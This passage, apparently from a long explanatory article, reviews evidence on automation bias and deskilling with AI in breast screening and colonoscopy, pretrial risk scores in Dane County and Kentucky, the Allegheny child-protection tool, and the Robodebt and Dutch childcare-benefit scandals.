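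Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. They had set out to show that the AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The estimated rate was 12% lower with the AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI method met that standard. Lund University announced that fewer cancers were missed, but the difference could be due to chance.

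Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. It rose mainly because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Later screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm.

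*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats the extra detection as a genuine benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This makes overdiagnosis less likely but doesn't rule it out. MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

Studies in other countries also found higher cancer detection with AI. After Denmark's screening programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of about 463,000 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests either way. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

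### Why the trials and the laboratory studies differ

The laboratory studies concentrated on cases where the tool was wrong, while MASAI's results covered every woman screened. Both sets of findings can be true, as they were for the students in the flight simulator. Suppose a tool misses 10% of the cancers in a screening programme, and the readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 points, as it did in Nottingham. Their overall sensitivity would fall by 3.2 points, which the tool would offset if it raised their sensitivity on the other 90% of cancers by about 3.6 points.

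A gain of that size is plausible because the program can find cancers that people miss. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software used in MASAI correctly classifies most of the cancers that radiologists find at screening and about half of the interval cancers. The simulated suggestions in Dratsch's experiment contained no such independent information, and the experiment was not designed to measure a benefit.

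The mix of cases also differed from that in screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. In the Nottingham experiment, 40 of the 60 cases were cancers and the tool was wrong on 28. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases to examine how a high share of cancers affects radiologists. The bias could run in either direction, since a reader who expects many cancers may search harder than one who reads hundreds of normal images a week.

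MASAI also used the program to decide where a second radiologist was most needed, which doesn't depend on anyone accepting or rejecting a suggestion. When the program was used to guide the radiologist, it marked a spot to inspect. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when doctors can check its output easily, as they can with a marked spot, but nobody has tested that explanation directly. The explanation is also incomplete, because the Nottingham tool marked spots too, and the readers using it still overlooked cancers it had left unmarked.

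The trial did not measure how often radiologists followed wrong advice, so automation bias may have delayed some women's diagnoses even though the method performed well overall. The trial also can't establish synergy, because it compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists but not with the program working alone.

A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD avoided some of the risk by hiding the AI's result from the radiologists. Two of them read each mammogram as usual while the program served as an independent third reader. If its risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The program could therefore add suspicious cases but could not lead a radiologist to dismiss one at the first reading. Because two radiologists still read every case, this arrangement doesn't save the reading time that MASAI did.

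### Colonoscopy after months with AI

None of these studies could show whether doctors get worse at working alone, the problem Bainbridge raised about plant operators. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

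AI that marks possible growths on the video raises this rate while it is switched on. Sánchez describes two randomised trials. In one, with 685 patients, the rate was 54.8% with the AI and 40.4% without it. In the other, with 1,058 patients, it was 29.1% with the AI and 20.3% without it. As in breast screening, the trials did not follow patients long enough to see whether fewer developed cancer or died.

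Budzyń and colleagues then examined records from four centres in Poland that had introduced AI into routine practice. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 examinations. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

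This is what we would expect to see from deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through regular use of a tool. But Sánchez points out that Budzyń and colleagues did not assign anyone at random, and that other things may have changed between the two periods. The patients may have differed, for example if the centres tended to use the AI for those most likely to have adenomas and examined the others without it. The rate may also vary with the season or have been falling already. The association remained after a statistical adjustment for some differences between the examinations, but the adjustment can't remove differences nobody recorded. A comparison with similar centres that had not adopted AI would help separate these explanations.

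Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less carefully when the AI was off. A change of habit might reverse within days of removing the tool, whereas lost skill would need retraining. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to tell which had happened.

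The distinction matters less to a patient whose doctor has the AI switched on, because the trials suggest that doctors find more adenomas with it than without it. It matters more when the system breaks down, when a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it, or when the AI misses a growth and only the doctor can catch it. If regular use makes doctors worse without the AI, later trials comparing the same doctors with and without it will overstate how much it has improved on the care patients received before.

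Sánchez found no other study that directly measured such a loss in doctors. The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas before they had AI, so their results can't show what happens to trainees who use it from the start. In an editorial on the Nottingham experiment, the radiologist Paola Clauser called for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists, and for research on how automation bias affects learning.

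## Risk scores given to judges and child-protection staff

Unlike radiologists, who can check a suspicious mammogram against a biopsy, judges who demand bail rarely learn whether it was needed, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released without it. Child-protection staff face similar uncertainty when they decide whether to investigate a family. Public agencies give both groups simple tools that predict what people will do, much as Burgess's parole scores did a century ago. Meehl's findings suggest that officials would usually do well to follow such scores, but they often don't.

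### How the Public Safety Assessment works

Soon after an arrest, an American court decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a checklist meant to inform that decision. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists nine factors that predict three outcomes: a missed court hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Apart from age, the factors all concern charges, convictions, past sentences and missed hearings. The calculation doesn't use race or gender.

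Each factor adds points towards one or more of the outcomes. Take an invented defendant, a man of 21 whom the police have arrested for shoplifting. He is awaiting trial on an earlier charge, has one conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor crime), and missed a court hearing eight months ago. No court has ever sentenced him to jail or prison. The PSA's published weights give him these points, with a dash where a factor doesn't count towards an outcome:

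| Factor | His record | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current offence is violent and he is 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
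| Earlier violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing before that | No | 0 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Reported result** | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

The table has eleven rows because two of them combine other factors. Fixed conversion tables turn the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6. The third total produces only a warning flag, which appears at four points or more.

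The result depends heavily on the pending charge. If the prosecutor had dropped it the day before, the man's score for a new arrest would be 3 instead of 5. The missed hearing adds the same points whether he was hiding from the police or in hospital. A judge who hears that he was in hospital has the kind of information that Meehl illustrated with the professor's broken leg.

The judge can see which factors the scores are based on. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) instructs courts to show all nine factors in each report and to keep the three scores separate. It also forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand, because they might make mistakes.

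Each court system writes its own policy to turn the scores into recommended conditions of release. With a 4, a 5 and no flag, one county might release the man with a monthly check-in, while another might require cash bail. Like the weights for the Denver police's bullets, the policy depends on a value judgment, here about how much risk to accept to keep people out of jail.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

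Dane County, Wisconsin, decided to introduce the PSA in 2017, partly because of concerns about racial disparities, and allowed researchers led by Harvard's Access to Justice Lab to test it. At a defendant's first hearing there, a judicial officer called a commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before leaving jail.

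*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised hearings rather than commissioners. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides had the PSA scores and a recommendation in a random half of hearings and had neither in the other half, so differences between strict and lenient commissioners cannot explain the results. But commissioners who use the PSA in some hearings may think along the same lines in hearings without it, which would make the two halves look more alike.

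*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The percentages below come from the counts in its 2024 preprint.

| | Commissioner did not see the recommendation | Commissioner saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
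| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |

Commissioners who saw a recommendation for cash bail still rejected it about half the time. Overall, seeing the PSA's recommendations reduced the number of decisions that differed from them by only about a fifth. The students in the flight simulator followed their aid much more often, but their aid was usually right.

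The total amount of cash bail hardly changed because the recommendations made some decisions harsher and others more lenient. Griffin and colleagues report, for example, how judges in the full trial treated defendants who scored 5 for a new arrest, like the invented shoplifter. With the PSA, 45% of these defendants got a signature bond, compared with 58% without it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

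### Counting mistakes that nobody could see

To judge whether the recommendations improved decisions, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake. One is releasing someone on a signature bond who is then arrested again, which court records show. The other is demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. This second mistake can't be observed directly, because once the commissioner demands cash, no one can see what the person would have done otherwise. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

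Randomisation offers a way round it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants. In the half without the PSA, commissioners give signature bonds to 600 people who then stay out of trouble. In the half with the PSA, the number is 580. Nobody knows how many defendants in total would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, but random assignment makes that number about the same in both halves. The missing 20 must therefore have faced cash bail. In general:

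extra unnecessary cash bail with the PSA = successful releases without the PSA − successful releases with the PSA

The researchers do not know who these people were or how many unnecessary demands for cash the commissioners made in total, but they can still calculate whether the PSA raised or lowered that number. The calculation assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision. A defence lawyer could violate that assumption by showing a client the scores, but this seems unlikely to happen often enough to matter much.

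Ben-Michael and colleagues found that commissioners made about as many mistakes with the recommendations as without them, with no significant improvement in predicting missed hearings, new arrests or violent arrests. Commissioners also got no better at telling which recommendations to reject.

An earlier analysis by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, also found that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions. There was preliminary evidence, which the researchers called only suggestive, that it made commissioners more lenient towards women in general and stricter towards men with high scores. The tool doesn't use gender, so if this pattern is real, it came from how the commissioners responded to the scores.

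### Would the score have done better alone?

This comparison has another gap because the PSA never decided a case by itself. When a commissioner demanded cash from someone for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, nobody could observe how that person would have behaved with a signature bond instead. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the range of results the PSA could have had in those cases, from best to worst.

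Even so, the study showed that always following the PSA would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while commissioners required it for about 25%.

How much this counts against the PSA depends on how bad one thinks an unnecessary demand for cash is compared with a release that ends in a new arrest. If the unnecessary demand is at least 1.78 times as bad, the data favour the commissioners over the PSA. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA was clearly better.

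For violent arrests, the commissioners do better than the recommendations even if an unnecessary demand for cash is only 0.35 times as bad as failing to demand it from someone who is then arrested. But only about 5% of the defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence, so by that standard most demands will be unnecessary under any policy that demands cash from 36% of them. The policy that turned the scores into recommendations may have been too strict, even if the scores were informative. A county could keep the same scores and demand cash only from defendants with the highest ones.

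The result doesn't contradict Meehl, who compared experts with rules that had the same data and the same goal. Here, the commissioners could also hear lawyers argue the case, and the county's recommendations reflected local policy as well as predictions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it for a yes-or-no answer on cash bail. It too would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioners did. The test used the model only as a simple tool, so we can infer little about what it could do if a judge discussed a case with it.

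### Why the outcomes did not change

In Griffin and colleagues' final results, which cover the whole trial, 28% of defendants were arrested again before their case ended when the PSA was available, compared with 27% when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed hearings, violent arrests, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either. The researchers concluded that the PSA had done neither good nor harm.

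They offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores missed court only a little more often than those with low scores. But this comparison may understate how well the PSA predicted. If commissioners demanded more cash from the riskiest people with high scores, those people may have spent longer in jail and had less opportunity to miss a hearing.

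The other explanation is that cash bail changed few defendants' behavior. The researchers estimated that only about 5% would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way with either. If that is right, even a perfect prediction would have been of little use to a commissioner who could only choose between the two.

Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct whenever the defendant would have been arrested again after release on a signature bond, even if paying bail would not have prevented the arrest. This complicates the count of mistakes. They acknowledge the limitation and explain that counting only preventable arrests would require stronger assumptions.

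The county did not immediately abandon the tool after these findings. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, commissioners may use the scores but do not have to follow them.

### Judges in Kentucky

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason.

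In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and that even these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. A trial that measured only the first few months would have overstated the law's lasting effect. Missed hearings and new crimes before trial also rose with the extra releases. A supporter of the law would see the judges' return to their old habits as under-reliance, but a judge who worried about those crimes might have called it learning from experience.

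Judges also overrode the scores more often for some defendants than for others, a pattern the economist Alex Albright studied in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a finding that matches her study: the racial gap grew after the score was introduced, for two reasons. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the scores more, so white defendants benefited more from the new default. And judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

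The first reason would widen the gap across the state even if every judge treated Black and white defendants identically. The second is harder to defend, although a judge may have seen something in the case that the data left out. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differing regional trends, so it is uncertain how much difference the score made.

### Faulty scores at a child-protection hotline

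When someone phones a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the county's records on a family into a score from 1 to 20. Those records can run to hundreds of items, from earlier reports of abuse to criminal cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues explain how the original version worked. One model estimated the chance that the authorities would later remove the child from the home, and another estimated the chance of another call about the child. For every child in the report, the software converted both estimates to the 20-point scale, with each step holding a twentieth of the cases. It showed the worker only the highest of these scores. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in". The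 worker could still decline to investigate, but needed a supervisor's approval.

After the launch, the county discovered that some database searches were wrongly returning zero, so the tool could treat a parent with a long record as having none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some fell on the wrong side of the threshold for mandatory investigation. The county disclosed the problem, which let the researchers compare each score workers saw with the one they should have seen.

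Child-protection workers followed the tool less often when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions changed noticeably after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* links their lower reliance on wrong scores to their access to the underlying records, where they could find the correct information about a family's history.

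The students in the flight simulator could follow the aid without looking at the gauges, but hotline workers had to listen to the call and consider the family's situation to do their job. A worker who had heard a caller describe a serious injury could find a low score surprising even without suspecting a software fault.

The study doesn't prove that workers knew the faulty scores were wrong. Wrong scores fit the facts of a case less well, so a person relying partly on their own judgement will disagree with them more often without noticing anything odd, though the effect on the family is the same. The researchers recalculated the "correct" scores later, and some differences arose because information about a case had changed since the call. The score the worker saw in those cases may have been the best available at the time.

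The study also cannot show that the workers' decisions protected children. It measured whether they moved away from a wrong score, and even a correct score predicts removals or calls, not harm itself. A hostile neighbour can prompt a second call about a family, and abuse can continue for years without anyone reporting it. Allegheny County's official web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, makes a broader claim, describing the score as an estimate of the chance of "harm within two years".

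People may also catch some mistakes more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on Maryland judges who were given recommended sentences that people had sometimes miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

### Racial gaps and injured children

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the Allegheny tool did not significantly change racial disparities in the workers' decisions. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions at the same hotline with what would have happened if the score alone had decided. Over four years of calls, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated was 9 percentage points, but would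 have been 20 points under the score alone.

In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. For example, a long official record can reflect poverty or frequent contact with public services as well as danger to a child. A smaller racial gap could also mean that workers left some Black children in danger, so it is not necessarily an improvement. Cheng and colleagues reported more mixed results on accuracy. Their comparison also depends on the cutoff chosen for an automatic investigation, which the county never had to set because it did not use the tool alone.

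Child injuries are a better test of whether a tool helps than removals, because removals are the agency's own decisions. In *Better Together?*, the economists Grimon and Mills (2025) measured injuries in a field experiment in Colorado, where child-protection teams received risk scores for a randomly chosen set of reports. Children whose reports came with scores had fewer hospital visits for injuries, and racial disparities narrowed.

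The researchers think the teams achieved this because a quick summary of a family's history left more time to discuss the allegation itself, an explanation based partly on the teams' notes. The teams did not investigate whichever families scored highest. Serious injuries are rare, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and a team that discusses every report may use a score differently from a worker deciding alone. Still, this is the best evidence here that a simple tool can improve decisions about children even when staff don't defer to it.

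Allegheny County still describes its tool as part of its screening process and has helped other places that are considering similar ones. Its web page lists an evaluation of the tool's introduction, another of its effects, and an ethical review. The reviewers judged the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. That reason is sound only if accurate predictions of official action are a good guide to which children need help.

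### When overriding a score helps

These cases contradict the idea that people always defer to simple scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that whether people defer depends on the type of question. Most research on automation bias involves diagnosis, such as whether an engine is on fire, where a correct answer already exists and someone could in principle find it. Research on people ignoring algorithms mostly involves predictions about human behaviour, where every method makes frequent mistakes. People who see a tool make these mistakes may stop trusting it, even if their own predictions are worse.

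The pattern fits, but other differences could also explain it. Bail decisions are public, and a judge may be criticized for releasing someone who later commits murder but is unlikely to be criticized for keeping a harmless person in jail. Hotline workers also hear details that never reach the database, while the pilots and students had little information beyond their instruments.

The Allegheny workers had a good reason to override the tool when the records contradicted its score. In Kentucky, some of the overriding looks more like old habit, and it affected Black and white defendants unequally. In Dane County, the commissioners spared some people unnecessary cash bail by overriding recommendations, but seeing the recommendations did not help them identify the wrong ones.

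People also differ in how well they override scores. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override a bail algorithm. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than chance. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. A court that tracked only how often its judges followed the score could not tell the two groups apart.

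## Welfare agencies that acted on faulty automated flags

Hotline workers in Allegheny County could compare a family's score with its records and reject a score that didn't fit. Two national welfare agencies left far less room for this kind of judgment. In Australia, software treated a mismatch in someone's reported earnings as a debt, often without an official examining the case. In the Netherlands, officials examined the cases that a program selected, but applied the rules so strictly that small mistakes ruined families. Official inquiries into both scandals help to show how much of the harm came from people deferring to a computer.

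### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in Australia's 2015–16 budget to recover overpaid benefits. According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, the Department of Human Services used an automated process to find gaps between its income figures and the tax office's. A gap was a reasonable basis for asking someone about their earnings, but it didn't prove that they owed money, because benefits depended on income in each fortnight, while the tax office's figure covered a longer period, often a whole year.

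As the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) explains, the department's system averaged the employer's figure by dividing it evenly among the fortnights under review if the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the gap, or agreed with the figure.

An invented example, with a simpler rule than the real one, shows what could go wrong. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of $600 in each. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and works for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The agency cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above $100 that a person earns in a fortnight. She earned nothing while she was claiming, so the agency paid her the right amount. But her employer reports $26,000 for the year, and averaging spreads it over all 26 fortnights:

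assumed income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

assumed overpayment = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight

false debt = 13 × $450 = $5,850

If the agency asks her whether she earned $26,000 that year, she will truthfully answer yes, and the debt will stand.

The error would not have occurred if the employer had reported the right starting date and the system had averaged over only the 13 fortnights she worked. But correct dates would not protect a casual worker who stayed on one employer's books all year and got shifts only in the second half. Averaging can also hide real overpayments. Under the same rule, someone who earns nothing in one fortnight and $200 in the next should have their payment cut by $50, but averaging their income to $100 a fortnight produces no cut.

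Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the public inquiry into the scheme, explains in Austaxpolicy that the method assumed stable earnings all year, which many people on benefits don't have. The assumption was especially likely to be wrong for students, because the Australian tax year and the academic year don't coincide, so one tax year can include months of full-time study and months of work.

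### Making recipients disprove the debt

Income averaging and the comparison of welfare records with tax records both predated Robodebt. Self-Employed Australia, an association for independent contractors, reproduces the inquiry's account of what changed. Compliance officers had previously spoken to recipients, examined their files and used legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the department could act on the tax data without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. It sent recipients an income figure for a period that might not match the time they had worked, and left them to provide details that contradicted it. Those who didn't could face a debt and an automatic 10% penalty, which would bring the invented debt to $6,435.

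A recipient who still had every payslip could correct the mistake. Someone who had moved house or lost the payslips, or who didn't understand the letter, was in a much worse position. The employer's payroll records might have settled the matter, but the department, not the recipient, had the power to ask for them.

This was also the scheme's legal weakness. A lawyer told LSJ that to recover an overpayment, the agency had to be satisfied that the person had been overpaid in that particular fortnight, which an annual figure can't establish. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful, and the government stopped using averaging in November 2019. According to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised.

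The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted this description in remarks titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day Holmes delivered her report.

### What the Dutch model scored

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what parents spend on registered childcare, up to 96% for those with low incomes. The tax authority pays it in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so parents may have to return some of the money. To catch errors early, the authority used a program called the risk classification model from April 2013 to November 2019.

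*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the Dutch finance ministry to parliament, explains how the model worked. Its developers gave it thousands of applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. From these it calculated which features, such as a long distance between home and nursery, were associated with mistakes, and how much weight to give each one. Every month, it scored new applications and changes to existing ones from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The highest-scoring ones went to officials for checking, and the number sent depended on how many the staff could handle.

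The score estimated whether an application contained an error. An application could be incorrect because of a forged contract or a misunderstood form, so a high score was not evidence of dishonesty. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) still treats the model as fraud detection, because the tax authority's policy documents described such checks as a way to find both abuse and mistakes.

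The Dutch officials who checked the applications knew only that the system had selected a case. They saw neither the score nor the reasons for it, so they could not tell whether the distance to the nursery or the parent's income had caused the flag. A judge who receives the Public Safety Assessment, by contrast, can see that a missed hearing raised the score and ask about it.

Selection alone delayed payments. When a new application was selected, the tax authority held back payment until an official had checked it, which sometimes took several months. If parents were already receiving the benefit, it kept paying the existing amount and held back only the increase they had requested. Amnesty International's statement that selected parents had their benefits suspended is therefore too broad, though a family that had just lost income could badly need the increase.

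### How nationality entered

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Applicants without it got a higher score. Those with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The finance ministry gave two reasons for including the indicator. Around the time the model was built, a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Officials had also found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch citizenship, some of whom struggled with the procedure.

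So the indicator may have predicted errors, at least at first. That is a reason to help people with the form, but it doesn't follow that they should face more suspicion. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) ruled in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax authority could have used less intrusive means and had no objective justification for the distinction. The regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

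The tax authority had already removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. Parents' nationality could still influence the score indirectly. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) discloses that another indicator measured how long a person had held a citizen service number, which the model's documentation describes as a way to determine how long they had been in the country.

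No single indicator could put an application among the riskiest, and the people selected usually differed from other recipients in several ways. The ministry found that officials had checked about 79,000 people, including applicants for rent benefit, after the model selected them between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch citizenship were over-represented. People with low incomes receive the largest benefits, which explains part of this pattern, but the ministry acknowledged that it could not rule out bias.

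Officials also singled out people by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, though the alert concerned at most 2.5% of them.

### From a small mistake to financial ruin

The worst damage came after parents were selected. Until the end of 2019, the tax authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent could lose the entire benefit for failing to meet one condition, such as by missing a signature or falling slightly short on their own contribution.

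Suppose a year of childcare costs €20,000 and a mother is entitled to 90% of it. She receives €18,000 and must pay the remaining €2,000 herself, but pays only €1,900. On the strict interpretation, the tax authority could reclaim the full €18,000 because of the missing €100. A richer parent who made the same mistake would owe less, because she would have received a smaller benefit.

Officials could also label a parent a fraudster for even the smallest mistake. According to Amnesty International, a parent with that label who had to repay more than €3,000 automatically received a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without anyone checking whether it was true. The second label barred the parent from repaying in instalments, so the mother in the example would have to repay €18,000 at once. The tax authority used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment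 plans more quickly.

Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. Some families lost their homes, and others suffered mental illness or divorce. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent the authorities had wrongly accused of fraud, then resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By the middle of that year, about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

Not all of these cases can be attributed to the model. Amnesty International itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, and some families were investigated because officials suspected their childcare provider. In 2022 the finance ministry was still planning to compare the people the model had selected with those who had applied for compensation.

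### Whether automation bias explains the harm

In many Robodebt cases, no official made a decision that automation bias could have distorted. The system sent the letter, averaged the income and raised the debt, so it was no longer a decision-support tool, and only the recipient was left to check the result. Some recipients may have paid because they assumed that a government computer must be right, but others paid because they had lost their payslips. The department's records would not distinguish the two groups.

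The Dutch officials decided every case, but they never saw the model's score, so they could not give too much weight to a high one. The mistakes they found were also often real. An official who reclaimed €18,000 over an unpaid €100 was right that the €100 was unpaid. The injustice was in the penalty, which did not depend on how accurately the model selected cases. With a perfect model, officials would have found more small mistakes and might have ruined more families.

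Automation bias could still have contributed in less obvious ways. An official who knows that the system selected an application may check it more closely, or mistake innocently missing information for a sign of fraud. Testing this would require mixing randomly chosen applications in with the selected ones, without telling the officials, and comparing how they treated identical mistakes in the two groups. The tax authority did have officials review some randomly chosen applications to improve the model, but the ministry's letters contain no such comparison.

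Some officials did see the scores. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that nobody had used the model in investigations of organised benefit fraud, then corrected this in April 2022. A team that screened reports of abuse had received the risk scores and could pass them to fraud investigators. A high score could easily have made a parent look guilty to those officials, although it only estimated the chance of an error. The ministry ordered an outside investigation into how widely the scores had spread and how this had affected people.

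Automation bias is possible in the Dutch case but explains little of what happened to families. Over-reliance better describes what the Australian department did as an organisation. Its files, experienced officers and power to question employers could all have exposed a false debt, but it designed a process that did not use them.

### Savings, missing checks and ignored warnings

The rival explanation is that managers and ministers caused agencies to act on faulty flags. They decided how much a flag would count for, who would check it, and what would happen to people who couldn't answer it.

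Money was one motive in both countries. The lawyer interviewed by LSJ said the Australian government was looking for efficiencies and easier ways to raise revenue. In the Netherlands, the tax authority had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their costs. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive, since money taken from innocent parents counted towards the target as much as money taken from criminals.

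Those in charge had also been warned. Before Robodebt began, Australian government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law. An outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in 2018, but its advice remained a draft. The Royal Commission recommended that proposals for new policies state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point. It also recommended that departments finalise draft advice or record why they had not.

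The Dutch deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013 and concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. In 2016 and 2017, four public advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. When the data protection authority asked about nationality in 2017, the tax authority replied that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this reply had not been fully correct.

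The finance ministry's review of the model found that staff regularly evaluated whether the software worked, how officials handled the cases and how much money it brought in. Until the end of 2019, however, they did not pay enough attention to what the model was for or which people it kept selecting. Staff could therefore report success every year while the same vulnerable families remained at the top of the list.

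The inquiries largely support this explanation. Only two of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations are specifically about automated decision-making, and another two are about exchanging data with the tax office. Most of the others deal with legal advice, debt collection, outside oversight and the treatment of recipients and frontline staff. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), from a later Dutch parliamentary inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, lists as its first conclusion that wrong choices were made in designing, introducing and carrying out the law.

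Public inquiries set out to establish who was responsible, so they question ministers and read memos rather than run experiments on how officials judge a file. They would therefore tend to find organisational causes even if individual officials' deference to the flags had also mattered. But organisational causes can also explain the cases in which nobody reviewed the flag, while automation bias among officials can't explain those cases.

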